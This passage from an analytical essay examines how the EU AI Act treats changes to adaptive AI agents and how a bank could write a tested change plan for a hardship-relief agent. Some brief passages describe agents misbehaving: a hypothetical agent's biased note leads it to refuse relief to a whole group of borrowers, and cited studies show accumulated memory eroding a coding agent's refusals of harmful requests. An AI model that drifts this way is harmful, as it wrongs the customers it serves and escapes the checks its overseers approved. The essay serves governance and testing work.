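A medical device maker in the United States needs the FDA to authorize its plan. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a credit system carries out its own conformity assessment, so the bank that built the hardship agent would both write the plan and decide whether it was good enough. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A bank could write that "the agent's decisions will change as it gains experience" and then treat every note as planned. A regulator could fairly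 object that this sentence determines nothing in advance, but might not read it until something had gone wrong.

It is also unclear whether the hardship agent "continues to learn", since it changes its notes but not its weights. The question may matter less than it seems, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes for every high-risk system.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit agent designed around this clause. The agent can change only its harness, the software around the language model, and only through a set of edits that its designers fixed beforehand. The provider can list those edits in its documentation. But the design has no way to monitor bias, so a permitted edit could disadvantage a group of borrowers without anyone noticing.

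### The hardship agent's changes

There is little official guidance on these questions. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published none specifically on agents as of early 2026. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25, and final guidelines on high-risk classification were due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

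The answer is clearest when the agent's purpose changes. Suppose the bank starts using its agent to decide who may buy credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies. That moves the agent from one listed high-risk use to another, and CERRE thinks regulators can assume that such a shift is substantial. Using the agent for new loan applications is less clear because it stays within the credit category. The answer may depend on the bank's documents, since the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has written. New loans are a new purpose if the documents describe "relief on existing loans", but may not be if the documents describe "decisions on consumer credit".

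**Retraining** the default-risk model on newer data of the same kind is usually routine, particularly if the bank planned it. But a retrained model may be more accurate overall and less accurate for some groups, such as self-employed borrowers, which could affect compliance. The bank would have a stronger case for calling the change routine if its plan had set an accuracy limit for each group.

**Edited instructions** can count as a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) applies to "a change to an AI system", whichever part of the system changes. This weakens an argument that *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests companies might make, that they haven't substantially modified a system if they adjust the model through prompts instead of fine-tuning, even if the effect is the same. CERRE lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may alter a system's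 risks. The high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so an edit that makes the agent refuse more single parents would be a much stronger candidate for reassessment than one that makes it too generous, which may mostly cost the bank money.

**A new tool** may or may not affect compliance. One example CERRE gives of a change that may do so is adding functions that let a system use outside tools and operate more autonomously. A tool that sends payments fits that description, but a calculator hardly does. Raising the agent's limit from three deferred payments to six adds no tool, yet it may be easier to classify, because cases that used to go to a person would no longer do so, and human oversight is one of the requirements the bank had to meet.

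How the Act treats **a vendor's update** depends on what the bank anticipated. The bank can plan to adopt a new snapshot once it passes a fixed set of tests, but it can't run those tests before a change the vendor doesn't announce. *Update Opacity* (2026) warns that updates to outside software components can become unplanned changes that affect compliance and so trigger reassessment. If that happened, the bank would be running a legally new system without knowing it. CERRE finds little in the Act on how companies should tell each other about modifications, so the bank would need a contract that requires the vendor to notify it.

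**Memory** is the hardest case. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft technical standards for the Act don't cover memory that builds up across sessions, even though such memory can take a system beyond what its provider assessed. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. That conclusion wouldn't necessarily rule out the hardship agent, because the bank can trace much of the drift by testing the agent with dated copies of its notes.

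CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates, which could include notes, has added up to a substantial modification. It also wants routine changes to remain exempt, to avoid discouraging improvements. Technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series that includes this analysis, and they would benefit from the exemption. Periodic checks are a sensible way to limit it.

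Notes also make it harder to say when two copies of an agent are the same system. Suppose the bank runs one copy in Lyon and another in Lille, each with its own notes. They are identical at launch but may decide similar cases differently a year later. If a regulator finds a fault in the Lyon copy, it has to decide whether its order also applies to the one in Lille. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for this. He proposes comparing the two systems' functions, the standards they must meet and how well they meet them. He uses the same test for one system over time. That seems too strict for an adaptive system if even a small change in accuracy would make it a new one.

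### Feedback loops

If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 also requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

The hardship agent could easily create a feedback loop. Suppose it handles three taxi drivers who fail to resume paying, and it writes a note that taxi drivers rarely resume paying. It then refuses relief to the next 40. Some of them default because they got no relief, and when the agent learns of the defaults, it treats them as further evidence for its note. The bank could interrupt the loop by sending some of these cases to staff and deleting notes based on only a few customers.

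A bank might try to escape this duty by arguing that writing notes isn't learning. But it would then have trouble relying on Article 43(4), which applies only to systems that learn.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

If the bank built the hardship agent itself, it is the provider from the start. If it bought the finished agent from a software company, it is only a deployer, a user with fewer duties. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A single employee could therefore make the bank responsible for a new conformity assessment by editing the agent's instructions.

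The original provider must then provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one. A different paragraph, which has no such exception, requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help they will give. CERRE considers it unclear whether a vendor that has forbidden high-risk uses must still help under that paragraph.

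Article 25 assumes that somebody decided to change the AI system's purpose. Suppose a bank gives its staff a general office assistant, and an employee asks it to clear a backlog of emails. The assistant finds requests for hardship relief among them and starts ranking the customers by their ability to pay. CERRE doubts that Article 25 suits cases where the purpose emerges from an agent's own behaviour, and asks who should be responsible.

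The European Commission's draft may put some of the responsibility on the vendor. If a vendor presents a product as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's marketing promotes them. This approach is stricter than judging a product only by its maker's claims.

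### Two tests for a medical device

The clinic's renewal agent would almost certainly need an outside assessment under EU device law, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. Its maker can have compliance with the Act assessed as part of the device procedure, but still faces two tests when it changes the agent.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses its own concept of a significant change in its transitional rules. A device with a certificate under the older directives can stay on the market for a time if its design and intended purpose don't change significantly. A group of national device authorities has published guidance on this test, with a flowchart and examples of software changes that do and don't count as significant. CERRE recommends it as a model for AI Act guidance. Makers of devices approved under the current regulation generally need approval for changes that could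 affect safety or performance.

Replacing the renewal agent's language model would probably meet both tests, but other changes might meet only one. If the maker stopped recording which notes the agent used for each renewal, the change could breach the AI Act's record-keeping requirements even though the agent would treat patients exactly as before. Conversely, a retraining that the maker had planned under Article 43(4) might still need approval under device law because it could affect safety.

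During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to regulate devices mainly through device law, according to Nannini and colleagues. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists a relief mechanism for particular sectors in the final text, which could reduce some of the duplication.

Neither test deals well with devices that depend on each other. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward, which are looser for low-risk patients. The first vendor retrains its system within its plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose this moves 100 of 1,000 patients from high risk to low. The ward system may now raise the alarm later for those 100, although nobody has changed it.

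No single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed. The Commission's draft would treat linked systems as one when classifying them, and doing the same when judging changes would be logical. However, each vendor assessed only its own product, so the hospital has no baseline assessment of the combined system. A bank is better placed because it runs both its default-risk model and its hardship agent, and can test them together before releasing a refit.

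## Writing a change plan for an AI agent: a worked example

Suppose a bank regulator borrowed the FDA's approach and let a bank submit a change plan together with its hardship agent. The plan could probably cover retraining, most vendor updates and many edits to instructions, but it couldn't sensibly cover new tools or higher limits. It could cover memory only if the bank kept the agent from using new notes until someone had tested them.

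### The draft plan

The plan has to define a version of the agent, because a test result applies only to the version the bank tested. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, study data-analysis agents and define a version as everything that can change a decision: the language model and its settings, the instructions, tools, workflow, code and thresholds. For the hardship agent, this would include the default-risk model, the notes and any policy documents the agent looks up. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that new documents can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code.

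The bank also needs test cases. It could take past requests and have two experienced employees agree on the right decision for each under the bank's policy. The agent succeeds if its decision matches theirs and its reply contains no wrong figures. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of cases when the regulator approves it. The plan separately defines serious failures, such as deferring payments on the wrong customer's loan, because a high success rate could hide them.

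The employees' answers need checking too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

To pass the "full test" in the table, a new version must be at most 2 points worse than earlier approved versions and have no serious failures in 3,000 cases.

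| Change | Can the plan list it? | Test before release | What needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained default-risk model | Yes, with the same data sources and type of model | The model's own validation, then the full test | New kinds of data or a new type of model |
| Vendor's update | Yes, as a move to a new dated snapshot | The full test | A new vendor, or a forced update that fails the test |
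| Edited instructions | Yes, if the edit doesn't change who qualifies | The full test, and a review of changed decisions | Any edit to eligibility or authority |
| New tool or higher limit | No | None under the plan | Every such change |
| Memory built up in use | Only the procedure for adding notes | The full test for each new set of notes | A higher cap on notes, or a new kind of note |

A higher limit counts as a new purpose because the existing test cases don't include the larger requests that staff have been deciding. The same is true of a new group of customers, such as small businesses. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) notes that an agent's users and scope can expand after approval, and recommends that risk and compliance staff approve any material change. The plan could still let the bank lower the limit, since that only sends more cases to staff.

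A vendor's update needs the full test even if the new model comes from the same family. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised a hypothesis-testing agent's estimated false-positive rate from 8.2% to 78%, although the rate was supposed to stay at or below 10%. A change in output format can also break an agent that uses structured output to call other software, such as a loan system. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some Claude versions changed the format of their structured output.

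Unannounced updates don't fit the plan, because the bank can't test them first. The same study found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. A dated snapshot may not fully protect the bank either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as an evaluator and found a clear effect in May 2026 but none in an identical rerun in June. It attributes the difference to a silent update. That is one case, and Chauvin and colleagues flagged no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored.

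The bank could run a fixed set of cases through the agent every day and send requests to staff instead if the answers shift. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes something similar for announced updates. The firm would suspend the agent and revalidate it before putting it back into use, with no waivers for higher-risk agents.

For edited instructions, an average isn't enough because it can hide new failures. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies which cases people should read. It also misses a reply that gives the right decision with the wrong interest figure. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of small open-weight models, where the newer version is typically better on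 average. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 121 to 296, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

### How many cases the tests need

The plan requires a run of cases with no serious failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, each case would pass with probability 0.99, and 300 independent cases would all pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a bank that sees no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate 95% bound, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without a failure. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an agent that handles 50 requests a day on 250 working days would have about 12 serious failures a year.

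One failure in 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 0.16%. The bank can't keep adding cases until the bound falls, because choosing when to stop based on the results invalidates the calculation. If it wants to tolerate one failure and still claim a bound of 0.1%, it has to commit to about 4,750 cases beforehand.

The bank can avoid some of this testing by making certain failures impossible. Sun and colleagues prove that if an agent can only choose among fixed paths, and even the worst choice is safe, the safety guarantee holds whichever language model does the choosing. In the hardship example, the loan system could reject any deferral on a loan that doesn't belong to the customer who wrote in, so a vendor's update couldn't cause that failure. As with trading limits, this doesn't help with judgments such as who deserves relief.

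The success rate needs a different calculation, because the bank has to estimate it for both versions. With *n* cases per version and a true rate of 95%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / *n*). The bank wants at most a 5% chance of passing a version that is really 2 points worse, which takes a distance of 1.645 standard errors. It also wants an equally good version to pass 80% of the time, which takes another 0.842. The 2-point margin must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors:

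*n* = 2.487² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470 cases per version.

With this many cases, the new version passes if its measured rate is no more than about 0.7 points below the old version's. An equally good version would still fail one time in five. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of cases needed, to about 5,900.

The formula is for testing each version on different cases. The bank can use fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same ones. If only 4% of cases switch between right and wrong, half in each direction, about 620 are enough. But the bank won't know that share in advance, so 1,470 is the safer number for the plan.

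A plan should not rely only on whether the difference in performance is statistically significant. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes such a rule at China's medical device regulator, which treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance differs significantly from the last registration. With 200 cases per version, a fall from 95% to 91% would not be significant, so the change would count as minor. A company could therefore avoid review by testing on fewer cases. Under the hardship agent's plan, a smaller test is harder to pass.

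### How small losses add up

If the bank compares each version only with the one before it, ten updates that are each 2 points worse would take the success rate from 95% to 75%. The test above would stop most updates that are a full 2 points worse, but it passes one that is 1 point worse about a third of the time. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because with enough cases an update that is 1.9 points worse passes almost every time.

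Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep", which arises when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea to the change plans that the FDA had just proposed. They simulated a manufacturer that keeps submitting new versions of a disease-detection program. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

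They compared six approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version in three of their scenarios.

| Policy | Rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve | Retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Approve everything | Becomes useless | 71% | 96% |
| Reset | Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% | 96% |
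| Baseline | Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% | 96% |
| BAC | Compare with every approved version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| BABR | Like BAC, but allow more approvals after clear improvements | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| Fixed | Never update | 79% | 70% | 57% |

Reset lost about 7 points in the first scenario through a series of approvals that each looked acceptable. Baseline prevented that loss but did badly in the second scenario, because it let the improved program get worse again as long as the program still compared well with the weak original. Never updating was the safest option in the first scenario and by far the worst in the third.

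The hardship agent's plan should therefore compare each update with every version approved so far. But the vendor may have retired the language model in the older versions, in which case the bank can't run them on new cases. The bank could add a fixed floor of 93%, measured against its employees' decisions, since that check doesn't depend on the vendor.

As with medical devices, frequent testing also increases the chance that a bad update passes by luck. If the bank tests a new set of notes every month for a year and all twelve sets are 2 points worse than the version they are compared with, each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one set passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The bank could divide a total error rate of 5% equally among the twelve tests, but each test would then need about 2,900 cases per version.

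Sun and colleagues divide the error rate unequally. The first update gets about 61% of the budget for updates, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The shares never add up to more than the total, so a firm doesn't have to fix the number of updates in advance. They tried the method on one agent that compares drugs and another that decides whether to launch product features. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The target for false positives was 5%. Without checks, the rate reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second, but with the method it never exceeded 4.5%.

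Both agents were tested on new simulated data after every update. When Sun and colleagues reused one fixed set of cases for the drug agent, versions above the 5% target passed in 4 of 20 runs. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a related problem in ordinary prediction models. When developers accepted any update that scored better on validation data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same or worse on new data. For gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

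*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops ways to reuse cases more safely, partly by telling developers less about the results. The alternative is to collect new cases for each test, but monthly tests with 1,470 new cases would need 17,640 a year, and the hardship agent handles only 12,500 requests. Quarterly tests would need 5,880. If two employees each spend ten minutes on a case, that is 1,960 hours of work a year, almost as long as one employee would need to decide all 12,500 requests at the same speed. A bank with ten times as many requests would need no more test cases, so plans like this favour large banks.

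### Repeated runs are not new cases

The calculations assume independent trials, so a bank that is short of cases cannot assume that running 300 of them ten times each gives 3,000 trials. If some kinds of case always fail and others always pass, the repeats add no information, and the bound stays at 1% instead of falling to 0.1%. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between cases and half from chance, 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 545 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.55%.

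Repeats are still useful because agents vary a great deal from run to run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, gave five agents 108 professional tasks and ran each task five times under identical conditions. Depending on the agent, the result varied between pass, partial success and failure on 18% to 46% of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found low consistency in all of them, even with randomness set to the minimum where the vendor allowed it. Many also did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often.

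An average of 95% can therefore describe two different agents. One always handles the same 95% of cases correctly and gets the other 5% wrong, so the bank can find those cases and send them to staff. The other has a 5% chance of failing on any case, so two customers with identical facts may get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all cases, where *p* is the success rate on each case. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.81. The plan should set a minimum for this score as well as for the average.

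### Test customers and real ones

The bank can't just replay old conversations, because a customer's next message depends on what the agent has asked her. Developers usually have a language model play the customer, and the choice of model affects the result. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested one unchanged GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and the agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%. That spread is more than seven times the plan's 2-point margin, so the bank must keep the simulated customer fixed when it compares two versions of the agent.

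Keeping the simulation fixed doesn't make it realistic. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to complete shopping tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it did better with people than with simulated users. Its success rate also varied by dialect, from 51% with speakers of Standard American English to 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A hardship agent could pass its full test and still treat some groups of customers much worse, so the plan needs results from real customers in each group.

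Customers also change. If the agent scores 95% on spring's cases and its successor scores 95% on autumn's, the update looks harmless, but the old version might have scored 97% on the autumn cases because they were easier. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, 2026) separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the new cases by running the old model on the new cases too. It calls the change due to the model "learning", which in this example would be minus 2 points. A bank that relied only on the 93% floor would miss that loss. The paper also measures what the new model has forgotten by testing it on older cases.

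Changing conditions weaken the statistical guarantees as well. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for preventing bio-creep control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues had already simulated a case where which of two versions was better kept changing. Under BAC, the program ended 14 points below one that never changed, though the average gap over the whole period was about 2 points. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

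### Decisions that change later cases

Feng and colleagues left out software that prescribes treatment, because its success depends on what happens to patients afterwards. The hardship agent is closer to that kind of software than to a program that reads scans. The agent's deferrals prevent some missed payments, and the bank may later retrain its default-risk model on the resulting records. The retrained model could associate hardship with a low risk of default, when the deferrals had kept those customers from defaulting. Its risk estimates would fall, and the agent might then grant more relief.

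Customers also respond to the agent. If it grants a borderline request 30% of the time, a customer who asks three times has a 66% chance of getting a yes, assuming the answers are independent. A test that runs each case once would miss this. Sun and colleagues allow only one binding run per decision for the same reason. The bank could likewise make the agent's first decision stand unless the customer's circumstances change or a person reviews it.

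The bank could also send a random 5% of requests to staff, so that it has some decisions the agent didn't make. That is about 625 cases a year, so collecting 1,470 would take more than two years. The agent would still influence these cases indirectly, because some customers will have dealt with it before or heard what to write in a request.

### Giving memory a version

If the agent writes notes during the test, each of the 3,000 cases tests a slightly different agent. If the bank turns note-writing off for the test and back on afterwards, the agent starts to differ from the tested version with the first live case. Either way, the test doesn't measure the agent that customers will use next month.

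The plan solves this by letting the agent read only from an approved snapshot of its notes. The agent writes new notes to a separate store that it can't read. Every quarter, staff remove bad notes from the new store, add the rest to a copy of the snapshot and run the full test on the result. Sun and colleagues impose the same condition on agents that learn from their own work. This makes the hardship agent a series of locked versions, much like the medical devices that already have change plans. The agent learns more slowly, since a useful note from January may have no effect until April.

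The plan should also cap the number of notes, at 200 for example, so that staff can read them all. It should require each note to draw on several cases, because in the simulation by Shao and colleagues a single well-rated refund changed an agent's behaviour. Reading the notes won't catch every problem. In another of their experiments, a coding agent summarised strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and after three rounds it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%.

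The bank therefore has to test for harm directly, with and without the notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses this design, measuring safety before and after agents build up memory while the language model stays the same. If the notes are the cause, the bank can reset the agent to an earlier snapshot or remove all its notes. *MemEvoBench* (2026) offers some evidence that this works, since unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the researchers removed faulty memory.

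A reset is safe only if the bank has tested the resulting combination of notes and language model. Suppose the bank approved its January notes with one language model, switched to another in March, and finds a problem in May. If it restores the January notes, it will be running them with a model it never tested them with, and the vendor may have retired the old model. The plan should therefore require the bank to test every new language model with the current notes and with no notes, so that it always has an approved version to fall back on.
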